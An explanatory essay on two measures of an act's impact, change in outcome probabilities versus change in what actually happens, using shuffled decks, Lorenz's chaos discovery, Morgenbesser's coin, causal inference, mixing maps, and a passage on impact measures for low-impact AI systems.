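# Changing the odds versus changing what happens: two measures of an act's impact

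## What is the difference between changing the odds and changing what happens?

An act can change how probable a later event is, and it can change whether the event happens. These effects usually go together. A driver who drinks makes a crash more probable, and sometimes has a crash that a sober driver would have avoided. But an act can have one effect without the other, and then the question "how much difference did this act make?" has two answers. The weather is the famous example, and a deck of cards is a simpler one.

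### A shuffled deck

Suppose a dealer has thoroughly shuffled 52 cards and, just before turning over the top one, thoroughly shuffles them again. The same card ends up on top only 1 time in 52, so the extra shuffle changes the card she turns over about 98% of the time. But each card's chance of coming up is 1 in 52 both before and after the extra shuffle. If a gambler has bet on the queen of hearts, the extra shuffle may well decide whether he wins, but he has no reason to pay for it or to pay to prevent it.

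The philosopher Derek Shiller uses a deck in much the same way. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle, Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out, does not change any card's chance of coming up afterwards. (His real subject is history, and whether the generations between an ancient act and the present do the shuffling.)

A *trajectory* is one complete course of events from a starting state onwards. Here, one trajectory runs from this shuffle through this order of cards and the seven of clubs to the gambler's walk home. An *outcome distribution* assigns a probability to each possible outcome, given an act and a stated body of information. Measuring how much an act matters requires comparing it with an alternative, which here is leaving the deck alone. *Trajectory divergence* is how far the course of events after the act differs from the one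 that would have followed the alternative. *Distributional impact* is how far the act changes the outcome distribution, compared with the same alternative. The extra shuffle nearly always produces trajectory divergence, but it has no distributional impact given what the gambler knows.

The odds must be measured against "a stated body of information" because the same shuffle can change them by different amounts for people who know different things. Suppose an accomplice has glimpsed the top card. For him, the extra shuffle lowers the chance that this card is on top from certainty to 1 in 52, which is about as large a change in the odds as an act can make.

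How finely we describe the outcomes also matters. If the bet is only on red or black, the extra shuffle changes the result half the time instead of 98% of the time. Grouping many exact states into one broader event in this way is called *coarse-graining*. In Shiller's example, putting a cold drink down without a coaster might eventually move billions of tons of dust around the planet without altering a single political appointment, so the same act could have a vast effect on the dust and none on politics.

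An act can also change the odds but usually leave the result the same. Suppose a cheat replaces a random card in a shuffled deck with a second ace of spades. The chance that the top card is an ace of spades nearly doubles, from 1.9% to 3.8%. But in 51 cases out of 52 he has not touched the top card, so the dealer turns over the same card she would have turned over anyway.

### Lorenz's rounded-off numbers

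The atmosphere seems to do on its own something like what the dealer does when she deliberately mixes her cards. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, discovered this by accident around 1960 while running a simplified weather model with twelve variables on an early computer. To look more closely at part of a run, he stopped the computer, typed in a line of numbers it had printed earlier, restarted it and went for coffee.

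In an account quoted in *Chaos at Fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), Lorenz says he returned after about an hour, when the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and found that the new numbers were nothing like the old ones. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, then compared the printouts line by line. The runs agreed at first but soon differed in the last decimal place, and the differences doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared somewhere in the second month. The machine was working properly, but it calculated with more digits than it printed, and Lorenz had typed in the printed numbers, which he had rounded to three decimals to save space.

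One of those numbers was 0.506127, which went back in as 0.506, according to Olivia Campbell (2025), in *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon—but not how you think*. The arithmetic fits the story rather well. The error is 0.000127; twelve doublings multiply it by 4,096 and bring it to 0.52, as large as the number itself; and at four days apiece twelve doublings take 48 days. Typing the number in a thousand times more exactly would have bought Lorenz only about ten more doublings, or forty days. (She dates the run to 1961, but by Motter and Campbell's account Lorenz had already mentioned the effect of rounding at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960.)

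This is *chaos*, deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. "Deterministic" means that the present state fixes everything that follows, and Lorenz's program had no random element. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos, chaotic systems are also nonlinear, meaning roughly that effects are not proportional to causes, and aperiodic, meaning that they never settle into a repeating cycle.

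Motter and Campbell point out that the rounded-off run was just as representative of the model's behaviour as the original. Rounding changed the model's day-to-day weather, but that is no reason to think it changed the kind of weather the model produces.

Even if the present fixes the future, we need probabilities because nobody knows the present exactly. Weather forecasters therefore run an *ensemble*, which is many runs of one model from slightly different starting states. Fifty runs is typical, according to Palmer (2024) in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, and the chance of rain on a phone's weather app comes from such a set. Each run is a trajectory, and the fifty together give an estimate of the outcome distribution. If it rains in fifteen of them, the forecast is roughly a 30% chance of rain. Palmer describes relief agencies that fix a threshold probability in advance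 and send food and medicine once the forecast passes it, before the storm arrives.

Shiller instead considers probabilities that would exist if the laws of nature left some events to chance. Even someone who knew the present perfectly could then give only the odds of those events.

### The lecture of 1972

In a 1963 lecture, according to Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*, Lorenz quoted a fellow meteorologist's remark that, if Lorenz was right, a sea gull could permanently change the weather by flapping its wings once. The butterfly first appeared in the title of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science on 29 December 1972, which asked whether one flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas.

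Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, begins with two propositions to put in proportion the question of whether a butterfly's flap can set off a tornado. If a single flap can help generate a tornado, then so can every other flap by the same butterfly, the flaps of millions of other butterflies, and the activities of countless more powerful creatures, including humans. And if a flap can help generate a tornado, it can "equally well be instrumental in preventing" one. People who know only the title tend to take it as a statement about the power of small things, which is a much less careful claim than the text makes.

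He goes further and proposes that, over the years, minuscule disturbances "neither increase nor decrease the frequency" of tornadoes and other weather events. The most they may do is change the sequence in which the events occur. This is close to the extra shuffle, which gives a different card from the same deck.

Lorenz only proposes this, though, and gives no measurements to support it. He spends the rest of the talk on whether a flap can even reorder the weather. The frequency of tornadoes over the years is also not quite the same as the chance of one on a particular afternoon. A disturbance might shift the odds for tomorrow without changing the long-run count.

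Lorenz thought the evidence that the atmosphere is unstable in this way was overwhelming but short of proof. In simulations, small errors in the large-scale weather pattern doubled in about three days. Errors at the scale of single clouds doubled in hours or less, and then seemed to cause errors in the large-scale pattern. A butterfly's influence is harder to judge because it starts in one tiny volume of air. It might spread only where the air is already turbulent, and it might never cross the equator, which lies between Brazil and Texas. So Lorenz left his title question unanswered, and meteorologists still disagree about whether a real butterfly's flap could lead to a tornado.

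He also saw why nobody can settle the matter by experimenting on the real atmosphere. Someone who disturbs it can observe what follows, but not what would have followed without the disturbance. Trajectory divergence is the difference between those two courses of events, so researchers can measure it only in a simulation, where they can run the same day with and without the disturbance.

### Two verdicts on a cup of coffee

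If wing flaps do grow into storms, then so do sneezes and the warm air over a cup of coffee. Given long enough, the actual world and one in which the coffee stayed in the pot would have different storms, with different people in their way. In the popular book *Fluke*, the political scientist Brian Klaas asks whether an accidental phone call or a missed motorway exit could change history. In a hypothetical example from Shiller, someone picks a different cereal in the shop, which changes a roommate's breakfast and then the roommate's dinner plans. This changes the hour at which two friends have sex, and the couple conceives a different child.

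If we measure an act's impact by what actually happens, every trivial act has enormous influence. By Lorenz's first proposition, millions of butterflies can be credited equally with the same tornado, because removing any one of their flaps might prevent it.

An act that changes what happens may barely change the odds. In Shiller's example, a shopper buys one brand of cereal instead of another. The purchase would be momentous if it changed the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, but a change of 10⁻²⁰ would not make it momentous. Even with a change that small, a particular genocide may turn out to happen that would not have happened if the shopper had chosen the other brand.

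So the butterfly has either a vast influence or hardly any, and the facts about the air are the same on both counts.

### What hangs on the choice

Philosophers who analyse causation in terms of difference-making rely on two tests. The first is *counterfactual dependence*, which holds when the later event would not have happened without the earlier one. The second is *probabilistic dependence*, which holds when the earlier event makes the later one more or less probable. The tests are known to disagree in some cases. A rooster's crow is a good sign that sunrise is near, but the sun would rise even if the rooster were silent. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, argues that the butterfly is a case of the opposite kind, which philosophers have hardly studied. In a world identical except for the missing flap, there is no tornado a month later. Yet the probability of a tornado is about the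 same with or without the flap, because chaos spreads any small range of starting states over nearly everything the weather can do. Whether the butterfly *causes* the tornado therefore depends on which test one uses. Park corrects another philosopher, Barry Loewer, for writing that a flap off the coast of Africa can make a difference to the probability of a Caribbean storm.

Credit and blame raise the same difficulty. In *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2021) imagines raising his right hand. Light bounces off it into space, where it disturbs one thing after another without end. Given infinite time, he reasons, that one gesture will save a scientist from a fatal fall, kill another, start wars and bring about great poems. He finds it bizarre to think he deserves credit or blame for any of this. But if the worth of an act lies in its actual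 effects, he has to count them all, and the total is plus infinity added to minus infinity, which is undefined. The argument depends on some speculative physics, as he admits, because the universe has to keep producing new star systems by chance long after its stars have burned out.

A more practical version of the worry concerns the long-run effects of everyday acts on later people. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that, on plausible assumptions about these effects, the usual moral rules against doing harm require us to do as little as possible with our lives. Counting only changes in the odds seems to avoid such conclusions, but it leaves out what actually happened to people. A family whose house was flattened by the tornado has lost it whatever the odds were, and it would be strange if that loss didn't matter ethically.

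In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) want to build AI systems that pursue a goal while changing the rest of the world as little as possible, so they need a definition of "little". This is hard to define because everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and the effects compound. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he ate apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein think the breakfast should not count as high impact, since any number of minor things could have swung so close a vote. They propose looking at which changes one could have predicted beforehand.

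Measures of impact that compare single histories have trouble with such cases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a review of attempts to penalise AI systems for side effects, describes methods that compare what followed an agent's actions with one specific history in which it did nothing. In a chaotic environment, the two histories will differ considerably even if the agent was harmless. The review favours comparing probabilities, averaged over every disturbance that did not come from the agent, though it reports that no working method for doing this was yet known. A score based on single histories would rate the breakfast cook the same as someone who stuffed the ballot boxes for Alice, since in both cases she wins and otherwise would have lost. A score based on probabilities would rate them differently, at least as long as the cook did not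 know how apricots would affect this particular voter.

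## How are the two kinds of impact measured, and when do they disagree?

Suppose a coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads if you act one way and a 0.6 chance if you act another. Your choice changes the chance of heads by 0.1. It could change which side comes up 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, depending on how the result of a toss under one act corresponds to the result under the other.

### The size of a change in the odds

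The usual measure of distributional impact is *total variation distance*. To calculate it, take each possible outcome, find the difference between its probabilities under the two acts, ignore any minus signs, add up the differences and halve the total. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under the two acts, then

distance = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

*Mixing Times, Strong Stationary Times, and Coupling* (Valiant and Wootters, 2025) calculates this distance for the two coins. The probability of heads differs by 0.1 and so does the probability of tails, so the distance is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The sum is halved because any probability one outcome gains must be lost by others, so the sum counts each change twice. The distance is 0 when the odds are identical under both acts, and 1 when the acts have no possible outcome in common. Shiller calls the same quantity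 a "probability shift" and uses it to judge how much everyday acts affect history.

The distance also equals the largest change in the probability of any event, where an event can group several outcomes together. So if the distance is 0.001, the choice of act cannot change the chance of winning any bet on the outcome by more than 1 in 1,000.

The distance is 0 for the extra shuffle of a well-shuffled deck. It is 1/52, or about 0.019, for the cheat who swaps one of the other 51 cards for a second ace of spades, because the ace's probability rises by 1/52 and the other cards' combined probability falls by the same amount. If we care only whether the top card is red or black, the cheat's distance falls to about 0.010. Roch (2023) proves in the textbook chapter *Coupling* that grouping outcomes together never increases the distance. A distance that is small under a detailed description therefore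 stays small under every coarser one, but a large distance may disappear when we ignore details.

### Pairing the outcomes

Trajectory divergence is harder to measure because it compares two outcomes, and only one of them ever occurs. Probability theorists deal with such comparisons by means of a *coupling*, a rule that pairs the chance events under one act with those under the other. Formally, it is a probability distribution over pairs of outcomes. The first member of each pair must have the odds that go with the first act, and the second member the odds that go with the second act. Once we have chosen a coupling, we can measure divergence as the probability that the two members of a pair differ. (This records whether the outcomes differ at the chosen level of description, and ignores by how much.)

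Suppose a wheel numbered 1 to 10 decides how the coin lands. The coin lands heads on 1 to 5 under the first act and on 1 to 6 under the second. If the wheel would have stopped on the same number under either act, the results differ only when that number is 6, which happens one time in ten.

Now suppose each act would have had its own separate spin. The coin lands heads under the first act and tails under the second with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The reverse has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the results differ half the time.

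The final case uses a single spin again, but under the second act the coin now lands heads on 5 to 10, which is still six numbers out of ten. The two acts now give the same result only when the wheel stops on 5, so their results differ nine times in ten.

| Coupling | Heads under both | Heads under first only | Heads under second only | Tails under both | Probability of differing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
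| Closest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Most opposed | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |

In every row the coin lands heads 50% of the time under the first act and 60% under the second. Someone with a record of a million tosses under each act still could not tell which row is correct. Mixing the couplings can give any value between 0.1 and 0.9.

A fair die can make the gap between the two measures as wide as possible. Suppose a player rolls it, then picks it up and rolls again. Each number has a 1 in 6 chance on either roll, so the second roll has a distance of 0, yet it changes the number with probability 5/6. If the player instead turned the die to the next number up, or from six to one, the number would change every time, and each number would still have a 1 in 6 chance.

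### The coupling inequality

The probability of differing is never smaller than the total variation distance, though it can be far larger. Roch proves this bound, called the *coupling inequality*, in a few lines. For any event, such as "the die shows an even number", pairs whose members match add the same amount to its probability under both acts, so they cancel when we subtract one probability from the other. The change in the event's probability therefore comes only from the pairs that differ, and it cannot exceed their total probability. The total variation distance is the largest such change across all events, so it cannot exceed that total either.

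Some coupling always makes the probability that the two acts' outcomes differ equal to the distance between their odds. To construct it, we plot each act's odds as a bar chart and lay one chart over the other. The total overlap is 1 minus the distance. (For the two coins, it is 0.5 for heads plus 0.4 for tails, or 0.9.) With probability equal to the overlap, we draw one outcome from the shared part and assign it to both acts. Otherwise, we draw each act's outcome from the part of its chart that extends beyond the other. These two outcomes always differ, because no outcome's bar can be taller in both charts. Each act keeps its original odds, and the probability of differing is exactly the distance.

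So it is impossible to change the odds without sometimes changing what happens. Someone who shifts the odds by 0.1 must change the result at least 10% of the time. The cheat with the second ace does the minimum, since he changes the top card 1 time in 52 and the distance is also 1/52. (For the accomplice who has glimpsed the top card, the extra shuffle scores 51/52 on both measures, because only one coupling is possible when one of the outcomes is certain.)

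### Morgenbesser's coin

If the world is deterministic and we specify both acts exactly, there is a fact about which coupling is right. Each possible starting state leads to one outcome with the act and one without it, and those two outcomes form a pair. If some events happen by pure chance, this method fails, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what to put in its place.

*Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) describes the main example, which comes from Sidney Morgenbesser. Someone tosses a coin whose outcome is pure chance, and while it is in the air you decline to bet on heads. It lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. But Michael Slote, who published the example in 1978, suggested that this might be wrong, because the coin might have landed differently if you had bet.

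Neither side thinks betting affects the coin's chances, so the total variation distance is 0 for both. They disagree about the coupling. Morgenbesser pairs heads with heads and tails with tails, so your bet never changes how the coin lands. Slote's reply fits the independent coupling, under which the coin would have landed differently half the time.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington objects to Slote with a story about a lottery. Your rival has one-in-a-million odds of winning a lottery decided by pure chance, and he wins. You could have scratched your nose a minute earlier, but you didn't. Slote's view implies that your rival would almost certainly have lost if you had scratched it, and that you have reason to regret not doing so, which Edgington finds absurd.

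Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, accepts it. He thinks our intuitions come from a world in which coins and cards behave more or less deterministically. In his example, Doyle, a poker player, folds the three and five of clubs, and the next three cards are the ace, two and four of clubs, which would have given him an unbeatable hand. With an ordinary deck, the order of the cards was already settled when he folded, so he is right to think he would have won. But suppose a machine generates the cards by pure chance after the betting has begun. Holding fixed everything that causally affects the machine then fixes only the probabilities, so if Doyle had stayed in, he would have had the same small chance of getting those three cards as before.

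In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein says that most philosophers still side with Morgenbesser and argues that they shouldn't. The usual defence of Morgenbesser's verdict holds fixed whatever your bet does not causally influence, including how the coin lands. Loewenstein compares this with a case in which Susan pressed the button that tossed the coin, but Lucky, the man who might have bet, could have pressed it instead. The defence doesn't hold the result fixed if Lucky presses, because pressing the button causes the result. But the chance of heads is 0.5 whoever presses, and Loewenstein sees no good reason to hold the result fixed when the bet changes but let it vary when the person pressing the button changes.

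Goodsell offers a stranger argument, which starts with infinitely many coins, all isolated from one another, that by a fluke all land heads. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, any one of them would still have landed heads if the others had come up as infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. One extra coin cannot affect whether a collection contains infinitely many of each, so supposing this mix among the other coins is equivalent to supposing it in the whole collection. Therefore, if the whole collection had contained infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, every coin would still have landed heads, which is impossible. The argument assumes that two suppositions have the same consequences if neither can be true without the other. Most philosophers of logic accept this, though not all.

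There may be no right coupling at all. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines that you helped an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub. He says it is false that the next coin toss would have landed heads if you had gone to the pub, and also false that it would have landed tails. Robert Stalnaker's rival view is that both claims are indeterminate. Hájek thinks determinism doesn't help much. "If you had gone to the pub" does not specify whether you would have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a given second, and a difference that small might change everything that follows.

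The independent coupling implies that scratching your nose would almost certainly have changed the result of any large lottery held afterwards, even one in another galaxy that no signal from you could reach in time. So a high probability that the outcome would have differed is not evidence of influence if it comes only from pairing separate draws. The extra shuffle does influence the outcome, because the dealer physically moves the cards.

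### Trials and single patients

Statisticians meet the same problem in medicine. The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates questions about seeing, doing and imagining. "If I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" is an *interventional* question, because it is about doing something. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is *counterfactual*, because answering it means imagining what would have happened to the same headache without the aspirin.

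Pearl answers both kinds of question with a *structural causal model*. The model consists of background factors, whose values have probabilities, and equations that determine everything else from them (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, 2021). To answer an interventional question, we set the treatment to a chosen value and average over the background factors. To answer a counterfactual question, we calculate the outcome with and without the treatment using the same background values, which produces a coupling of the two outcomes. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that sampling separate patients for the two calculations would generally give a different joint distribution.

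Models like this tend to give the same answer as Morgenbesser. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* describes a version with a single equation, in which winning equals betting on heads multiplied by the coin landing heads, each counted as 1 or 0. The coin landed heads, so if the bet changes from 0 to 1, you win. The coin's result stays at 1 because the modeller has chosen to treat it as a background factor. Heitmann (2024), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation*, argues that structural causal models deal badly with statements whose consequences are probabilities, such as "if you had bet, you would have had a 50% chance of winning", and proposes a version that allows chance into the equations.

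Total variation distance is an interventional quantity, because calculating it requires only the odds under each act separately. The probability of differing is counterfactual, because it compares what would happen in the same case under both acts. A randomised trial of a drug, for example, can estimate total variation distance but generally not the probability of differing, since no patient both takes the drug and goes without it.

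Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, compare two groups of patients. In each group, 40% would survive without a treatment and 60% with it, so the distance is 0.2 in both. The treatment saves 20% of the first group and kills nobody, while in the second group it saves 50% and kills 30%. It therefore changes the outcome for 20% of patients in the first group and 80% in the second. A trial could not detect this difference, because it would produce the same results in both groups.

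A doctor who cares only about the number of survivors doesn't need to know which group she is treating, because the treatment saves a net 20% of patients either way. In general, the average difference in value between two acts is the same under every coupling. But a doctor who thinks killing a patient is worse than failing to save one would want to know which group it was.

Gilligan-Lee, Yīng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals*, reduce the problem to two variables with two values each. We can picture these as a switch and a lamp. In one version, a hidden coin toss before each use decides whether the lamp does what the switch says or the opposite. In the other, the hidden toss turns the lamp on or off and the switch does nothing. Either way, the lamp is on half the time whatever the position of the switch, so the distance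 is 0. But in the first version, flipping the switch would always have changed the lamp, and in the second it never would. No number of ordinary experiments can tell the two apart if each use comes with a new hidden toss. (A device that encoded the hidden rule in quantum states could, which is the paper's main result, though that is no help with patients.)

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar limit for computer models that learn to predict what follows an action. Fitting the observed odds, however closely, cannot determine what would have followed a different action with the same random disturbance. In one example, each action rotates a round cloud of possible outcomes by a different angle, which moves nearly every point but leaves the cloud looking exactly the same.

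Researchers can fill the gap with an assumption. For a treatment, they might assume that it never harms anyone, which picks out the closest coupling. For outcomes on a scale, they might assume that everyone keeps the same rank, so that the sickest patient on one dose would also have been the sickest on another. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial in which health scores average about 7.8 on a dose of 4 and 9.7 on a dose of 6. Alice takes the lower dose and scores 5. On the higher dose, she would have scored about 6.9 if patients keep their ranks or about 12.6 if the ranks reverse, and the trial data fit both assumptions equally well.

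De Lara calls the choice between such assumptions arbitrary and unfalsifiable. The statistician Philip Dawid concluded in 2000 that researchers should drop "metaphysical" questions about what would otherwise have happened to the same person and study only interventions. De Lara disagrees, because the usual definitions of harm, credit and individual fairness depend on the answers. I don't think the lack of a test makes the questions meaningless, but without one, any figure for an act's divergence depends partly on an assumption about what stays fixed.

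### Other ways to compare the odds

Total variation distance treats all differences between outcomes alike. If one act sends a storm to a certain spot and the alternative sends it elsewhere along the coast, the distance is 1 whether the two spots are one kilometre apart or a thousand. *Wasserstein distance* is the average distance between paired outcomes, using whichever coupling makes that average smallest, so it is 1 kilometre in the first case and 1,000 kilometres in the second. For outcomes on a single scale, Wu and Wang note that the best coupling pairs outcomes of the same rank. If we count every pair of different outcomes as exactly one unit apart, Wasserstein distance equals total variation distance.

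*Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much evidence an outcome gives, on average, about which act produced it. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's two probabilities, averaged over all outcomes using the first act's odds. For the two coins this is about 0.029 bits per toss, so telling them apart would take many tosses. The result depends slightly on which coin comes first. The divergence can also be infinite when the total variation distance is tiny. This can happen when an act creates a one-in-a-billion chance of something that was otherwise impossible, because a single occurrence would prove that someone had performed the act.

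All three measures depend only on the odds, and they are 0 for the second roll of the die, even though two independent rolls differ by 1.94 on average. Despite its name, Kullback-Leibler divergence does not measure trajectory divergence.

### Small shifts and large stakes

A small change in the odds can still matter a great deal if the stakes are high enough. Suppose each outcome has a value, such as an amount of money or a number of lives. The *expected value* of an act is the average of these values, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing one act over another can change the expected value by at most

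(highest value − lowest value) × total variation distance.

The closest coupling gives a quick proof. Under this coupling, the two outcomes differ with a probability equal to the distance. Their values are the same unless the outcomes differ, and even then the gap is at most the highest value minus the lowest. The expected values therefore differ by at most the distance times that range. Roch uses the same step in a proof about random walks. For a £100 prize on heads, switching from the 0.5 coin to the 0.6 coin adds 0.1 × £100, or £10, to the expected winnings, which is the maximum under the formula.

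A shift of 10⁻²⁰ in the probability of a genocide that would kill ten million people changes the expected number of deaths by 10⁻¹³, which seems safe to ignore. But a shift of one in a million in the probability that all eight billion people die changes the expected number by 8,000, even though under the closest coupling the act makes no difference 999,999 times in a million. Even a shift of 10⁻²⁰ would change the expected number by one if 10²⁰ lives were at stake.

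The formula gives only an upper limit, so an act that replaces one arrangement of dust with another can have a distance of 1 and make no difference to anything of value. If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the formula gives no upper limit, and an arbitrarily small shift in the odds can change the expected value by any amount.

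## Why can chaos change what happens and leave the odds almost unchanged?

In a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance can grow until it alters almost everything that happens. But if the system is deterministic, the disturbance's effect on the odds can never grow. A rule for doubling numbers shows how both can be true.

### Doubling a number

The *doubling map* is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part of the result. Starting from 0.37, it gives 0.74, then 0.48 (from 1.48), then 0.96, 0.92 and so on. Monthus (2023), in *Large deviations and conditioning for chaotic non-invertible deterministic maps*, describes it as the simplest example of chaos with both essential ingredients, stretching and folding. Doubling stretches the gaps between neighbouring numbers, and dropping the whole part folds the stretched line back into the range from 0 to 1.

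If two starting numbers are 10⁻¹⁰ apart, the gap is about a ten-millionth after 10 steps, a ten-thousandth after 20, and 0.1 after 30. After about 33 steps, it is roughly as large as the whole interval.

In binary, doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that has crossed the point, so 0.1011… becomes 0.011…. A number is in the upper half of the interval when its first digit after the point is 1, so whether it is there after 33 steps depends on the 34th binary digit of the starting number. Someone who had measured the start to nine decimal places would have no idea what that digit was.

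Now suppose there is a spread of possible starting numbers. According to Monthus, each step replaces their histogram with the average of its left and right halves, each stretched to full width. Averaging evens out the differences between the halves. Suppose one act makes high starting numbers more probable, with a histogram that rises in a straight line from zero at the left edge, and the alternative gives the mirror image. The chance of being in the upper half is 75% after the first act and 25% after the second, and the total variation distance is 0.5. One step later the chances are 62.5% and 37.5%, and the distance is 0.25. Each step halves this distance even though it doubles the gap between two nearby numbers, so after ten steps the distance is about 0.0005.

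### When the uncertainty dwarfs the disturbance

Those histograms were smooth and covered the whole interval. Suppose instead that we know only that the starting number lies in a range of width 0.01, with every value equally likely, and that an act adds 10⁻⁶ to it. The distributions with and without the act coincide except for a sliver at each end, and each sliver holds one ten-thousandth of its distribution's probability. The total variation distance is therefore 10⁻⁴.

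No amount of doubling can increase the distance between the two distributions. This follows from the *data-processing inequality*. *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples* (2012) states that applying the same function to two distributions, even a randomised function, never increases the distance between them. Roch's result about grouping outcomes is a special case. Cryptographers use the same inequality. *Average hardness of SIVP for module lattices of fixed rank* (2025) explains that an algorithm cannot push two distributions further apart just by processing a sample from one of them.

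The proof is short when the rule is deterministic. The starting number determines whether the number at step 19 is in the upper half, so the event "in the upper half at step 19" corresponds to a set of starting numbers. An act cannot change the probability of any such set by more than the total variation distance, which here is 10⁻⁴, so it cannot change the probability of the later event by more than that.

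The same act changes what happens for many of the possible starts. We can pair each start with the number 10⁻⁶ above it. If we join the ends of the interval into a circle, the members of each pair are about 0.52 apart around it after 19 steps. That is about half way round, so the act changes which half of the interval the result falls in for about 95% of the possible starts. But it changes the chance of the upper half by at most 1 in 10,000, because almost exactly as many results move into that half as move out of it. At later steps the share of starts with a changed result rises and falls, averaging about half.

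This limit weakens as we know the start more precisely. If we knew the start to within 10⁻⁵, adding 10⁻⁶ would give a distance of 0.1. If we knew it to within 10⁻⁶ or better, the two spreads would not overlap and the distance would be 1, so the inequality would put no limit on the later effect.

Anyone watching a butterfly can see whether it flaps its wings, so the possible states of the world with a flap do not overlap with those without one. The data-processing inequality alone therefore cannot show that a flap leaves the odds of a tornado unchanged.

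### When the starting regions do not overlap

For example, the first act might put the starting number in the interval from 0 to 2⁻³⁰ (about a billionth), and the second might put it in the next interval of the same width, from 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻²⁹. Within each interval, every value is equally probable. Numbers from the two intervals have the same first 29 binary digits and differ in the 30th.

| Step | Possible numbers after the first act | Possible numbers after the second act | Change in the chance of the upper half |
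|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ to 2⁻²⁹ | 0 |
| 28 | 0 to ¼ | ¼ to ½ | 0 |
| 29 | 0 to ½ | ½ to 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

For the first 28 steps, the choice between the acts doesn't affect whether the number is in the upper half, but at step 29 it completely determines this. At step 30 both spreads fill the whole interval evenly, and from then on the choice has no effect on the odds of anything.

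So an act's influence on the odds need not shrink steadily, and it can be total just before it vanishes. Whether a tiny act is negligible depends on when we measure its influence. Making the intervals a billion times narrower would delay the peak by about 30 steps but would not weaken it.

If the second act changed only the 30th digit, the two trajectories would also become identical at step 30, when that digit drops out. But a physical disturbance would usually change the later digits too, and then the trajectories would remain different even though the odds had become the same.

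### Mixing

This loss of influence comes from a general property called *mixing*. In 1902 the physicist J. Willard Gibbs compared it to stirring a drop of ink into a glass of water. Wherever the drop starts, stirring draws it into ever finer threads until the ink is spread evenly through the glass.

For a formal definition, take the set of all possible states and give it a total size of 1. Let A be any group of starting states and B any group of later states, and follow every state in A forward for a time t. The system is mixing if, for every choice of A and B,

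size of (A's states that are in B at time t) → size of A × size of B, as t → ∞.

If we treat sizes as probabilities and A has a size above zero, we can divide both sides by the size of A:

P(B at time t, given A at time 0) → P(B), as t → ∞.

So, after enough time, learning that the system started in A barely changes the probability that it is now in B. The philosopher Charlotte Werndl calls this "approximate probabilistic irrelevance".

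In a 2023 draft of his paper on the butterfly effect, Park illustrates mixing with the *baker's map*, which imitates kneading. The baker flattens a square of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. Park colours a starting point blue if it ends up in the top half of the square. After two rounds the blue points form broad vertical stripes, so a rough choice of starting region can guarantee that a point ends up in the top half or rule it out. After eleven rounds each stripe is 1/2,048 of the square's width. Any starting region much wider than a stripe is then about half blue, wherever it is, so the chance of ending up in the top half is about 50%.

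The definition guarantees that A's effect on the probability of B will eventually fall below any tolerance, however small, and stay below it. How long this takes depends on A and B. It may take longer if the starting region is narrower or the later event is described more finely.

### What reversible dynamics preserve

The baker's map is reversible and the doubling map is not, which matters for physics. Under the doubling map, 0.48 could have come from 0.24 or 0.74, and there is no way to tell which from the result. The baker's map is reversible because the baker can unstack the dough and squeeze it back. The binary digit that disappears from a point's horizontal position becomes the first digit of its height.

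In any reversible system, the total variation distance between two sets of odds over exact states stays constant. The data-processing inequality implies that this distance cannot grow whether the system runs forward or backward. If it shrank going forward, it would grow going backward, so it cannot shrink either. Barkan (2024), in *On the convergence of phase space distributions to microcanonical equilibrium*, proves that total variation distance, Kullback-Leibler divergence and many other measures are constant for all systems governed by Hamilton's equations, the standard equations of frictionless classical mechanics.

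If a sealed, frictionless world with a flap starts at a distance of 1 from the same world without it, the distance is still 1 a thousand years later, but the difference in the odds of coarse-grained events fades. To see how, we can place the two intervals from the table side by side along the bottom edge of the baker's square and let the height take any value. After 60 rounds, the digit that separates the two acts is the 31st binary digit of the height. Someone who measured heights to a ten-billionth could still tell which act had occurred, but at a precision of a thousandth they would find exactly the same odds after both.

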